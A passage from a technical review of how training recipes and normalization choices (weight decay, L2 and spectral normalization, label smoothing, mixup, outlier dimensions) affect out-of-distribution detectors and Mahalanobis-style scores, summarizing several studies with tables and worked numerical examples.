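More weight decay strengthens the guarantee, up to a limit. But the error term grows so fast with the number of classes that the bound is probably useless for a thousand classes. The bound is also only a lower bound on collapse, so it does not imply that networks without batch normalization collapse less.

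Pan and Cao trained simple networks with four or six layers on artificial data with four classes, using weight decay between 0.0001 and 0.01. Collapse increased smoothly with weight decay when the networks used batch normalization, but the relationship was unstable or reversed when they didn't. In another test they fixed $\gamma$ at different values, and smaller values gave more collapse in every setting except one, where collapse was nearly perfect at every value.

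They also trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and those with batch normalization collapsed more in most cases. On a small-image version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, a ResNet followed the prediction, but the VGG networks followed it only partly. As weight decay rose, features within each class became more similar, but so did features of different classes. These networks have batch normalization after convolutional layers instead of just before the classifier, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

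Pan and Cao's results imply that changing weight decay or removing batch normalization can alter the clusters that a distance score relies on. They ran no detectors, so their results don't show whether these changes would improve detection.

### Training on normalized features

L2 normalization during training gives every feature vector the same length before it reaches the classifier, so the network can separate classes only by direction. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022), in *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how this affects a detector fitted anew to each network. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 from 15 random starting points per setting. They then fitted a Gaussian to each class's features in each network and treated inputs with low density as unfamiliar.

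The table gives AUROC for house numbers, with the mean and the lowest of the 15 runs, and mean AUROC for CIFAR-100 images.

| Network | L2 | Epochs | House numbers, mean | House numbers, lowest | CIFAR-100, mean | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | no | 350 | 0.915 | 0.877 | 0.875 | 93.5% |
| ResNet18 | no | 60 | 0.912 | 0.848 | 0.824 | 89.8% |
| ResNet18 | yes | 60 | 0.938 | 0.924 | 0.881 | 92.7% |
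| ResNet50 | no | 350 | 0.955 | 0.903 | 0.871 | 93.9% |
| ResNet50 | no | 100 | 0.944 | 0.869 | 0.837 | 91.6% |
| ResNet50 | yes | 100 | 0.945 | 0.927 | 0.894 | 94.1% |

For a developer who retrains a model, the lowest runs may matter more than the means. ResNet18 models trained with the standard 350-epoch recipe, each with a newly fitted detector, had AUROCs from 0.877 to 0.949, depending only on the random start. With L2 normalization, the range was 0.924 to 0.961. The benefit was less clear for ResNet50, where the best run's AUROC fell from 0.987 to 0.955 while the worst run's improved. At equal training lengths, part of the gain may reflect faster learning, since the normalized networks were also more accurate.

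Normalization also produced much earlier collapse. After 60 epochs, ResNet18's NC1 was 0.17 with normalization and 2.69 without it. To test whether collapse improved detection, Haas and colleagues took unnormalized networks at epoch 50 and trained them directly on the collapse measures. AUROC rose by 0.038 in two epochs, compared with 0.008 under ordinary training. But AUROC fell again in nearly all the networks after about five epochs, and no collapse measure correlated directly with it, so collapse is at best part of the explanation.

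A follow-up, *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2023), used the length of the features before normalization as the score. Ordinary training pushes all features towards equal length, so their length carries little information. When the network normalizes its features, their original length no longer affects the loss, so the gradient with respect to a feature vector is perpendicular to that vector. A perpendicular step always lengthens a vector. For example, moving (3, 4) by (−0.8, 0.6) gives (2.2, 4.6), and the length grows from 5 to 5.10. Features that training moves a lot therefore become long, and unfamiliar inputs tend to have shorter features.

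With ResNet18, the AUROC of this score on house numbers rose from 0.778 to 0.974. Results were mixed for a ResNet18 trained on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, where AUROC rose from 0.657 to 0.854 on house numbers but fell slightly on CIFAR-100, and accuracy dropped from 46.5% to 39.9%. Lengths can also keep growing as training continues, especially without weight decay, so a length threshold set for one version of a model could easily be wrong for the next.

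Shortening features does not have the same effect as normalizing them. In *T2FNorm* (2023), a penalty on feature length cut the average length from 11.8 to 3.0 for familiar images and from 10.3 to 2.8 for unfamiliar ones. Features shrank by almost the same proportion in both groups, and detection AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.891. Normalizing earlier layers instead of the last one made detection worse than not normalizing at all.

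### Mahalanobis++: rescaling before scoring

Most developers cannot retrain a large pretrained model to improve a detector. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) left the networks unchanged and applied L2 normalization to their features only when fitting and using a Mahalanobis detector.

The ordinary detector assumes that every class follows a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, the lengths of a class's feature vectors should vary little. Müller and Hein found that in SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, they varied far more than that, both within and between classes. The same differences in direction and relative length produce larger differences in position when the vectors are long, so classes with long vectors spread more widely than classes with short ones. Averaging their covariances gives one that is too narrow for the classes with long vectors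 and too wide for those with short vectors.

A small example has two classes with four training features each. Class A has long features, (8, ±0.8) and (12, ±1.2), and class B has short ones, (−1.6, ±0.16) and (−2.4, ±0.24). The class means are (10, 0) and (−2, 0). Class A's variances along the two axes are 4 and 1.04, 25 times those of class B. The shared variances are 2.08 and 0.54. All eight training features score 2.1 or less, so a threshold of 3 accepts them.

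Dividing each feature vector by its length maps class A to (0.995, ±0.100) and class B to (−0.995, ±0.100). Both classes now have the same variances, 0 and 0.0099, so the shared covariance fits each class exactly. Adding 0.0001 to both variances makes the covariance matrix invertible. The table shows two new inputs, one from class A and one unfamiliar.

| New input | Features | Score before | Rescaled features | Score after |
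|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but long | (15, 1.5) | 4.0, flagged | (0.995, 0.100) | 1.0, accepted |
| Unfamiliar and short | (−1, 1) | 1.5, accepted | (−0.707, 0.707) | 29.7, flagged |

The first input points in the same direction as its class's training features and differs from them only in length. The second points 45 degrees away from class B, but the detector accepts it because the shared covariance is too wide for that class.

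Müller and Hein found that in SwinV2-B, long features received high OOD scores and short ones low scores, whether or not the inputs were familiar. Class variances also differed from the shared ones, and L2 normalization cut the measured mismatch from 0.26 to 0.12. Normalization lowered FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3% on NINCO, a set of images from classes absent from ImageNet.

They then tested 44 pretrained ImageNet classifiers on five sets of unfamiliar images. Average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 of the 44 models improved. The average includes an unusually large drop, from 95.5% to 44.5%, in one ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss. Without that model, the average drop would be about 6.6 points instead of 7.6.

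Four of the models are versions of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 that were pretrained on the same large image collection but differ in training recipe. They show how much the recipe can affect a refitted detector.

| ViT-B/16 version | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|
| augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| orig | 30.9% | 27.5% |
| miil | 47.1% | 30.4% |
| augreg2 | 54.2% | 38.2% |

The gap between the best and worst version fell from 28.5 points to 10.7. The "augreg" recipe, a tuned combination of augmentation and regularization, already produced feature lengths roughly matching those expected from a Gaussian, so there was little to correct. Two of the three models that got worse used this recipe, and the third is an ordinary ResNet-50.

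Normalization also fixed a failure on images that should be easy to detect, such as a single flat colour. These images produce small activations and therefore short feature vectors. Without normalization, the detector failed on 5, 10 and 14 of 17 kinds of synthetic image in three models, counting an FPR95 of 10% or more as a failure. After normalization, it failed on none.

In a later comparison, *MahaVar* also reports an overall gain, with L2 normalization raising average AUROC from 0.802 to 0.878 across three ImageNet networks and from 0.669 to 0.828 on CIFAR-100.

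Discarding length is not always right, however. The follow-up by Haas and colleagues found length very informative in networks trained to make it so. Complete normalization also makes detection work less well when the detector measures how sharply a network's output curves around an input. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that complete normalization makes this curvature nearly identical for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, whereas partial normalization improves detection.

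All these results concern refitted detectors. An update that multiplied every activation by the same positive number would not affect a frozen Mahalanobis++ detector, because the rescaled features would stay the same. Rescaling would not protect the detector from an update that rotated the activations.

### Spectral normalization and distance-aware networks

Rescaling features cannot help if the network has already mapped unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. Spectral normalization is meant to prevent this during training. It rescales each weight matrix to cap its spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

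The protection depends on residual connections. A residual block computes $x + g(x)$. If $g$ multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most $\alpha < 1$, it can cancel at most a share $\alpha$ of the original distance. After $L$ blocks,

$$(1-\alpha)^L\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^L\lVert x-x'\rVert ,$$

a bound that *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) also uses. With ten blocks and $\alpha = 0.1$, two inputs at distance 1 end up between 0.35 and 2.6 apart. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the lower limit is only 0.001, which would hardly stop feature collapse. Without the residual connection there would be no lower limit at all, because a block could map every input to the same point and still respect the cap.

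*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced this idea in SNGP, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process. SNGP combines spectral normalization with an output layer that becomes less certain as features move away from the training data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* replaced that output layer with the simpler density score that Haas and colleagues later used. SNGP did not constrain batch normalization, which can also stretch distances. With a gain of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, batch normalization multiplies differences by 10. Van Amersfoort and colleagues extended the cap to include it.

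Later tests support the geometric claim better than the claim about detection. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026), spectral normalization helped preserve the relative distances between nearby inputs in all eight methods tested. On a measure where 1 is perfect, it raised the score by an average of 0.21, while weight decay changed the score by only 0.01. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) also found less feature collapse, but attributed most of the benefit to the residual connections. Detection improved on simple tasks but not significantly on complex ones.

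Haas and colleagues (2022) tested spectral normalization with and without their own method, L2 normalization. Adding spectral normalization to an otherwise ordinary ResNet18 raised mean AUROC on house numbers from 0.910 to 0.923. When the network already used L2 normalization, mean AUROC rose only from 0.932 to 0.934.

*Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) found that spectral normalization had almost no effect in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.884 with or without normalization, and AUROC on house numbers was 0.941 with it and 0.945 without it. The experiment used a cap of 3, but the lower limit above requires a cap below 1, so the network had no guarantee against feature collapse.

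*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) also objects to the approach itself, arguing that a tighter limit on stretching concentrates features around their mean and so worsens feature collapse. That follows for absolute distances, but a refitted Mahalanobis score cancels a uniform shrinkage. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* points out a more serious difficulty, which is choosing the distance to preserve. Two photos of the same cat can differ more in their pixels than photos of a cat and a dog against the same background, so preserving pixel distances doesn't necessarily preserve the differences that matter.

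Adding a spectrally normalized layer to an existing transformer sets only an upper limit on how much that layer can stretch distances. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) adds such a layer to a pretrained vision transformer and assumes that the pretrained part does not collapse distances.

### Outlier dimensions in transformers

An outlier dimension is a coordinate of the residual stream with unusually large values across many inputs. A massive activation is an extreme value that appears at only a few tokens, often including the first. *QUIK* (2023) describes outlier dimensions with values up to 100 times as large as those of other dimensions, and cites evidence that each layer has the same outlier dimensions across datasets. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) reports that outlier dimensions appear early in pretraining.

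These studies mostly aim to store models in low-precision numbers, which is difficult when there are large outliers. None of them tested a safety monitor, so the effects on monitors below are inferences from arithmetic.

RMS normalization makes outliers useful to a network, because one very large coordinate shrinks all the others. Suppose 4,096 coordinates all have size 1, so their root mean square is 1. If one coordinate grows to 1,000, the root mean square rises to 15.7, and normalization shrinks the others to 0.064. A small learned gain can shrink the outlier itself afterwards. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) found this pattern in trained models. It then added a learned scale for each coordinate before RMS normalization, so that the network could control the coordinates' sizes through its weights. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, the persistent outlier dimension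 disappeared and the largest activation fell from 1,960 to 988.

Adam's dependence on the coordinate axes may also encourage outliers. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore train with Muon and use an RMS normalization with one gain for the whole vector instead of one per coordinate.

A single large coordinate can dominate a nearest-neighbour score. If two prompts have values of 1,000 and 1,010 in that coordinate and differ by 0.1 in each of the other 4,095, the large coordinate contributes 100 to the squared distance and the others together contribute 41. L2 normalization makes little difference, because it shrinks every coordinate of a vector by the same factor. Two vectors that share a value of 1,000 in one coordinate and have unrelated entries of size 1 in the others have a cosine similarity of about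 0.996. A well-estimated Mahalanobis distance avoids the problem because it adjusts for spread.

A linear probe fitted to unscaled activations may also rely too much on coordinates with large variation. Developers usually penalize large weights when fitting a probe, and these coordinates need only small weights to affect the score. Standardizing each coordinate removes this bias but can make a frozen probe more sensitive to changes in the model. If an outlier coordinate had a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 10 in the old model, a shift in the mean to 1,100 in the new one looks like a departure of 10 standard deviations on every prompt.

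Outlier coordinates can still affect distances after they are removed. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates a model's activations so that no coordinate stands out, and adjusts the weights so that the output stays the same. A rotation preserves every Euclidean distance and cosine, so the same large component still dominates both, even though it is now spread over many coordinates. A frozen probe's direction would need the same rotation to give the same scores.

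## OOD scores on one architecture trained in different ways

A developer who retrains a model often changes several training choices at once, such as the data augmentation, the length of training and the loss. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured how much such changes affect OOD detectors by testing 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. Since the architecture and the classes stay the same, differences between networks must come from the recipe or from random variation between training runs.

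The collection contains the standard ResNet-50, along with 15 networks that use adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist slightly altered images meant to fool it. Another 22 use unusual data augmentation, seven use contrastive or self-supervised learning, and ten use modern recipes tuned for accuracy. The last network has random convolutional filters that stay fixed during training.

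Krumpl and colleagues refitted every detector to each network, so their results apply to refitted detectors. They chose the detectors' settings using a validation set with both familiar and unfamiliar images, so the results may slightly overstate performance for a developer who has no unfamiliar images to tune on. The eight test sets fall into four categories: near (photos of classes that resemble those in ImageNet), far (less similar photos), extreme (handwritten digits and small pictures of clothes) and synthetic (artificial images such as noise).

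### Accuracy and detection

Several earlier studies found that more accurate classifiers are better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Krumpl and colleagues found this only up to the accuracy of the standard network, 76.19%. Below that accuracy, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38, mostly because of the adversarially trained networks. At or above it, the correlation was −0.08.

The second figure makes the decline look smaller than it is. It pools all combinations of network, detector and test images, so the large differences between detectors and between test sets obscure the effect of the network. The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* gives each network's average over all detectors and test sets. Among the 27 networks with at least 76.19% accuracy, the rank correlation between accuracy and this average is −0.58.

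| Training recipe | Accuracy | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.6% | 0.706 | 73.2% |
| Standard | 76.2% | 0.891 | 42.1% |
| AutoAugment | 77.5% | 0.895 | 40.2% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 0.841 | 52.9% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 0.897 | 40.8% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 0.797 | 58.9% |
| timm A2 | 79.9% | 0.867 | 55.1% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 0.743 | 62.9% |

Accuracy does not seem to cause the decline. AutoAugment and MixUp produce almost equally accurate networks, but mean AUROC is 0.054 lower with MixUp. AugMix slightly improves both accuracy and detection.

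Higher accuracy can help some detectors, because they tend to mistake misclassified familiar images for unfamiliar ones. If a network classifies a share $a$ of familiar images correctly, then

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}},$$

where the two terms on the right compare unfamiliar images with correctly and wrongly classified familiar ones. For the detector that uses the highest predicted class probability, these averaged 0.907 and 0.677. With both held fixed, five more points of accuracy would raise its AUROC by 0.05 × 0.230, or only about 0.012. A nearest-neighbour detector would gain even less, since its two values were 0.891 and 0.840. The effect of a recipe on the features or logits can easily outweigh such gains.

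Calibration, or how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy, does not reliably predict OOD detection performance either. Calibration error had a rank correlation of only −0.17 with AUROC, and most of that correlation came from adversarially trained networks.

### The pairing of network and detector

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among its possible sources. Suppose detector A has an AUROC of 0.90 on an old network and 0.70 on a new one, while detector B has 0.80 on both. The old network averages 0.85 and the new one 0.75, so the network affects AUROC. Both detectors average 0.80, so neither is better overall. If only the network had an effect, both detectors would score 0.85 on the old network and 0.75 on the new one. Each score differs from that prediction by 0.05. These differences are the interaction between network and detector,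 and they account for half the variance in this example.

| Source of variation in AUROC | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Category of unfamiliar image | 34.2% |
| Pairing of network and detector | 21.05% |
| Network alone | 9.7% |
| Detector alone | 7.1% |
| Pairing of image category with network or detector | 8.7% |
| Combination of all three | 8.7% |
| Remainder | 10.6% |

The pairing of network and detector matters more than the two do separately, so a detector's average quality is a poor guide to how it will perform on a particular network. Most detectors do badly on the near images whatever the network, and excluding those images raises the pairing's share to 33.4%.

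Krumpl and colleagues tested only one network per recipe, so their analysis does not separate the effect of the recipe from that of the random seed. The remainder reflects differences between test sets in the same category, so any seed variation is included in the shares that involve the network. A rough check is possible with one network whose "adversarial" training used alterations of size zero, which amounts to ordinary training. Its mean AUROC was 0.889, against 0.891 for the standard network. The drop of 0.148 with TorchVision 2 is far larger than this difference of 0.002.

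But averaging over 21 detectors may hide larger variation in individual ones. In the experiments by Haas and colleagues, one detector's AUROC varied by 0.07 between models trained with the same recipe from different random starts. Some of the 21.05% could therefore be due to chance.

### Specialists and steadier detectors

Krumpl and colleagues distinguish detectors that exploit particular features of standard training from detectors that work more evenly across training recipes. ReAct, which is in the first group, caps large activations before computing the energy score. Suppose a logit is the sum of five activations, which are (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) for a familiar image and (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 5) for an unfamiliar one. The sums are 5 and 5.8, so the unfamiliar image looks more familiar. Capping each activation at 1.5 changes the sums to 5 and 2.3, so the familiar image now scores higher.

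This works only if familiar images spread their activation evenly. If a new recipe gave the familiar image activations of (0, 0, 0, 0, 6), capping would reduce its sum to 1.5, below the unfamiliar image's sum. Krumpl and colleagues found that activations do become sparser under some modern recipes. The table gives feature statistics relative to the TorchVision 2 network, and FPR95 for two detectors. The max-logit figures use wildlife photos from iNaturalist as unfamiliar images.

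| Recipe | Total variance | Effective dimensions | Mean feature length | Near-zero activations | FPR95, max logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.20 | 0.49 | 2.91 | 0.01 | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 2.39 | 0.37 | 2.22 | 0.01 | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 1.34 | 0.42 | 1.40 | 0.07 | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct is the better detector on the first three networks but the worse one on the last, TorchVision 2. Dimensional collapse cannot explain this failure, because the TorchVision 2 features have about twice as many effective dimensions as the standard ones. They also have smaller norms and are much sparser, which is a more likely cause because ReAct depends on the size of individual activations.

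GRAM and fDBD were steadier, with performance falling by an average of 1.74% for GRAM and 2.17% for fDBD compared with the standard network. GRAM checks whether activations at several layers vary together as they did on the training images, and fDBD uses distances to the classifier's decision boundaries. Krumpl and colleagues give no average for ReAct or for SCALE, another specialist method that adjusts the size of the activations, but they describe a pronounced decline for both on the more accurate networks.

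Even so, SCALE had the best average rank of all 21 detectors, 5.15, followed by GRAM at 6.54. A developer might prefer SCALE if they can test detectors on each new network, but GRAM would be safer without such testing. A small test on four vision transformers showed a similar pattern, in which distance-based and statistical methods were more robust than those that reshape activations.

### Label smoothing and mixup

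Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, investigated which parts of a modern training recipe worsen OOD detection. They compared two generations of networks in torchvision, a library of pretrained image models. The newer ResNet-50 is more accurate than the older one (80.9% against 76.2%), but the AUROC of its maximum logit is lower (0.728 against 0.830). Judging by its accuracy, the newer network appears to be the TorchVision 2 network in the collection above, so the two studies are not independent evidence about it.

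The decline was not peculiar to ResNet-50. AUROC fell from 0.839 to 0.674 in a WideResNet-50 and from 0.803 to 0.773 in a MobileNetV2.

To isolate the cause, Xiong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on 200 ImageNet classes, starting from the old recipe and adding one ingredient at a time. Two kinds of ingredient change the labels as well as the images or the loss:

- Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to all classes. With a strength of 0.1 and 200 classes, the target for the correct class is 0.9005 and the target for each other class is 0.0005.
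- Mixup blends two images and blends their labels in the same proportions. CutMix instead pastes a patch of one image into another.

The table averages AUROC over the near and far test sets.

| Added to the old recipe | Maximum logit | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.870 | 0.865 |
| Label smoothing | 0.840 | 0.863 |
| Mixup | 0.865 | 0.861 |
| CutMix | 0.825 | 0.852 |
| Random erasing of image patches | 0.868 | 0.858 |
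| TrivialAugment (random image changes) | 0.868 | 0.857 |
| No weight decay on normalization layers | 0.872 | 0.857 |
| Averaging weights over training | 0.878 | 0.864 |
| Twice as many epochs | 0.870 | 0.865 |
| Full new recipe | 0.820 | 0.866 |

Label smoothing and CutMix clearly hurt the maximum-logit score. Plain mixup did little harm at this strength, but AUROC fell to 0.818 at the highest strength tested. With label smoothing, AUROC was 0.840 at a strength of 0.1, 0.847 at 0.5 and 0.813 at 0.95, so more smoothing was not always worse.

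It is less clear whether label smoothing or the combination of mixup and CutMix lowers AUROC more, because the supplement to *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* attributes the same set of results to label smoothing in one comparison and to mixup in another. Both lower AUROC whichever attribution is correct.

### Why the top logit becomes less informative

With ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient keeps raising the correct logit relative to the others as long as the predicted probability of the correct class is below 1. With the smoothed labels above, it stops doing so when that probability reaches 0.9005. The correct logit is then $\log(0.9005/0.0005)$, or about 7.5, above each of the others, and widening the gap would not lower the loss.

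Smaller logits do not by themselves make detection worse, since AUROC does not depend on their scale. The damage occurs when top logits shrink by a larger share on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. Suppose these shares are $r_{\text{in}}$ and $r_{\text{out}}$. A familiar image with top logit $s_{\text{in}}$ still outranks an unfamiliar one with $s_{\text{out}}$ only if

$$s_{\text{in}} > \frac{1-r_{\text{out}}}{1-r_{\text{in}}}\,s_{\text{out}}.$$

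If familiar logits shrink by 40% and unfamiliar ones by 10%, a familiar logit stays larger than an unfamiliar one only if it was originally more than 1.5 times as large. For example, a familiar image with a logit of 20 would drop to 12, while an unfamiliar image with a logit of 15 would drop to 13.5, so the unfamiliar image would wrongly rank as more familiar.

Xiong and colleagues measured the shrinkage and found that both label smoothing and mixup reduced top logits more on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. Random erasing and TrivialAugment barely changed them. The measurements are stronger evidence than the theory, because the proof assumes the unequal shrinkage. The derivation for mixup is also approximate, and its claim that mixup weakens the push on the top logit can be false when a network is very confident.

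### Retraining the last layer

If the damage is mainly in the logits, replacing the final layer should undo much of it. Xiong and colleagues used a method they call AugDelete, which kept the newer ResNet-50's features fixed and retrained only that layer, without label smoothing or mixup. Accuracy fell from 80.9% to 80.3%.

The table shows AUROC for four detectors. ASH removes small activations and rescales the rest before computing a score. NNGuide combines the energy score with similarity to the nearest training features.

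| Detector | Older network | Newer network | Newer network, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.830 | 0.728 | 0.831 |
| ASH | 0.840 | 0.535 | 0.817 |
| NNGuide | 0.867 | 0.658 | 0.775 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.806 | 0.799 | 0.799 |

Retraining one layer restored the maximum-logit score's AUROC, so the features must still have contained much of the signal. However, the score's FPR95 fell only from 84.8% to 63.1%, which is still worse than the 53.0% on the older network, and a developer who checked only AUROC would have missed this gap.

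The repair also worked less well on the smaller networks with a single added ingredient. With label smoothing, it raised AUROC from 0.840 to 0.849, less than a third of the way back to 0.870, so label smoothing seems to affect the features too. On the pretrained ImageNet networks, where the repair does help, using a tenth of the training images gave most of the benefit, and retraining the whole network for the same number of epochs brought little or no further gain.

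Xiong and colleagues also designed a training recipe that drops label smoothing and trains the network to give mixed images lower logits than ordinary ones. On ImageNet, it raised the maximum-logit AUROC to 0.848, with an accuracy of 77.7%. Both figures are better than the older network's, but the accuracy is lower than the newer network's.

### Changes that made little difference

Much of the new recipe had little effect on detection. Doubling the number of epochs barely changed either score. Averaging the weights over training slightly improved the maximum-logit score. The nearest-neighbour score moved by about 0.01 or less in most tests, and by 0.013 with CutMix alone. It was 0.001 higher under the full new recipe than under the old one.

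In the smaller CIFAR-10 networks, the full recipe improved the nearest-neighbour score from 0.918 to 0.950 and barely changed the maximum-logit score (0.893 to 0.891). A modern recipe can therefore be harmless or helpful, depending on the detector and dataset.

Xiong and colleagues use "adjusted weight decay" to mean removing weight decay from the normalization layers, so their experiment does not compare coupled with decoupled decay. It is relevant to Pan and Cao's theory of neural collapse, which relies on weight decay to keep the normalization gains small. Removing this decay changed AUROC by only 0.002 for the maximum logit and −0.009 for the nearest-neighbour score. But Xiong and colleagues did not measure collapse, so it is unknown whether the geometry changed.

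They trained each network with three random seeds and reported means without the spread. Their attempt to reproduce the old recipe gives some idea of the noise. On the same 200 classes, their runs averaged 0.866 with the maximum logit, against 0.870 for the published networks they used as the baseline. On CIFAR-100 the difference was 0.006. Changes of less than about 0.01 may therefore be due to chance, but the drops of 0.030 with label smoothing and 0.045 with CutMix probably are not.

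### The training loss

Changing the loss can improve or worsen detection. One network tested by Krumpl and colleagues used a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls the features of each class together and pushes different classes apart. It was slightly more accurate than the standard network (77.4%), but its mean AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.891 for the standard network. This is a single network, and its training recipe may differ in other ways, so the loss may not explain the whole gap.

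In the comparison by Xiong and colleagues, normalising the logits with LogitNorm raised AUROC on far ImageNet test sets from 0.852 to 0.915, with highest class probability as the score, but lowered it on near ones from 0.760 to 0.746. Accuracy was almost the same, at 76.2% and 76.5%.

### Learning rate and weight decay in vision transformers

Direct tests of the learning rate do exist for fine-tuning, despite the lack of them noted earlier. *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024), which predates their work on Mahalanobis++, tested 296 vision transformers from two public collections. These include 27 networks pretrained with different weight decay, augmentation and dropout on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset than ImageNet. Each of the 27 has two versions fine-tuned on ImageNet, one with a learning rate of 0.01 and the other with 0.03.

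The table shows four of the resulting networks, all trained with the same augmentation and without dropout. It gives FPR95 for a refitted Mahalanobis detector on NINCO's photos of unseen classes and on 17 kinds of synthetic image.

| Weight decay in pretraining | Learning rate in fine-tuning | Accuracy | NINCO | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 84.5% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 83.9% | 34.1% | 48.1% |
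| 0.03 | 0.01 | 84.3% | 36.3% | 47.5% |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 84.0% | 36.3% | 53.8% |

Accuracy and the NINCO results barely predict the failure on synthetic images. The failure is also specific to the detector, since the maximum logit missed at most 0.1% of synthetic images on each of the four networks.

The higher learning rate made the Mahalanobis detector worse on synthetic images in all 27 pairs, with an FPR95 between 27.5% and 83.1%. Müller and Hein do not report repeated runs with different seeds, but chance is an implausible explanation. If the learning rate had no effect, the probability of the lower rate doing better in all 27 pairs would be about 1 in 134 million.

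Weight decay in pretraining also affected FPR95. At the lower learning rate, all 14 networks with a decay of 0.1 had an FPR95 of 1% or less on synthetic images, while eight of the 13 with a decay of 0.03 had an FPR95 between 18.6% and 57.0%.

The networks in the other collection were fine-tuned from CLIP with different learning rates and weight decays. The Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 was often above 90% on these networks, while the maximum logit worked better, especially at lower learning rates. Several other settings also varied, including mixup and label smoothing, so these networks are weaker evidence about the effect of any one setting.

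Müller and Hein suggest that strong weight decay during pretraining gives the features a structure that suits Mahalanobis distance, and that a low learning rate preserves that structure, but they did not test this explanation. Their later work on Mahalanobis++ suggests that feature length may be involved, because normalising it fixed similar failures on synthetic images.

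## Anomaly detection in language models, and whether results from image classifiers carry over

Most of the evidence on collapse and optimizers comes from image classifiers. A language model is also a classifier in one sense, because it predicts the next token from a fixed vocabulary, but it differs from image classifiers in ways that matter for neural collapse. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, treated each token as a class and trained small transformers on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. None of the usual conditions for neural collapse held in this setting.

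| Condition for neural collapse | Language models trained on TinyStories |
|---|---|
| At most one more class than feature dimensions | 29,233 classes, 64 to 1,024 dimensions |
| Equally many examples per class | 16,000 on average, with a standard deviation above 32,000 |
| Identical inputs always have the same label | a comma follows "Once upon a time" only three quarters of the time |
| Training continues well past zero error | 1 to 10 passes through the data |

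A wider network could in principle meet the first condition, but no network can remove the ambiguity of text. Identical contexts produce identical features, so if "Once upon a time" is sometimes followed by a comma and sometimes by "there", the same feature vector belongs to both classes. The spread within both classes can then vanish only if their means are equal, which would violate NC2.

### Collapse measured in language models

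Since a simplex frame was impossible, Wu and Papyan tested whether the class means spread evenly over a sphere. Across 230 models with up to 205 million parameters, the means became more evenly spread as models grew and trained for longer, and the measured variation within classes fell. The classifier's weight vectors did not align with the class means. A weight decay of 0.1 produced more collapse than 0.0005, as results from image classifiers would suggest.

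The fall in within-class spread may be partly an artefact of the measure. Wu and Papyan divided the variance within classes by the fourth power of the distance between class means, so doubling every activation divides the measure by four even though the clusters keep their shape. The class means did get longer with width and training. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that this kind of measure created a false trend with model size in an earlier version of that work.

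In 14 pretrained models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Abrahao instead split the variance of the features into shares, which don't depend on the features' scale. In 13 of them, 79% to 91% of the variance was between contexts with the same next token. Full collapse would reduce this share to zero. Differences between ten broad categories of token accounted for only 4% to 12%. The shares showed no consistent trend with model size.

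Abrahao also proves that some spread is unavoidable. Consider a category of two tokens, "he" and "she". If every context that calls for one of them had the same features, the model would give "he" the same probability in all of them. For such a pair, the total variance $D$ of the features satisfies

$$D \ge \frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I,$$

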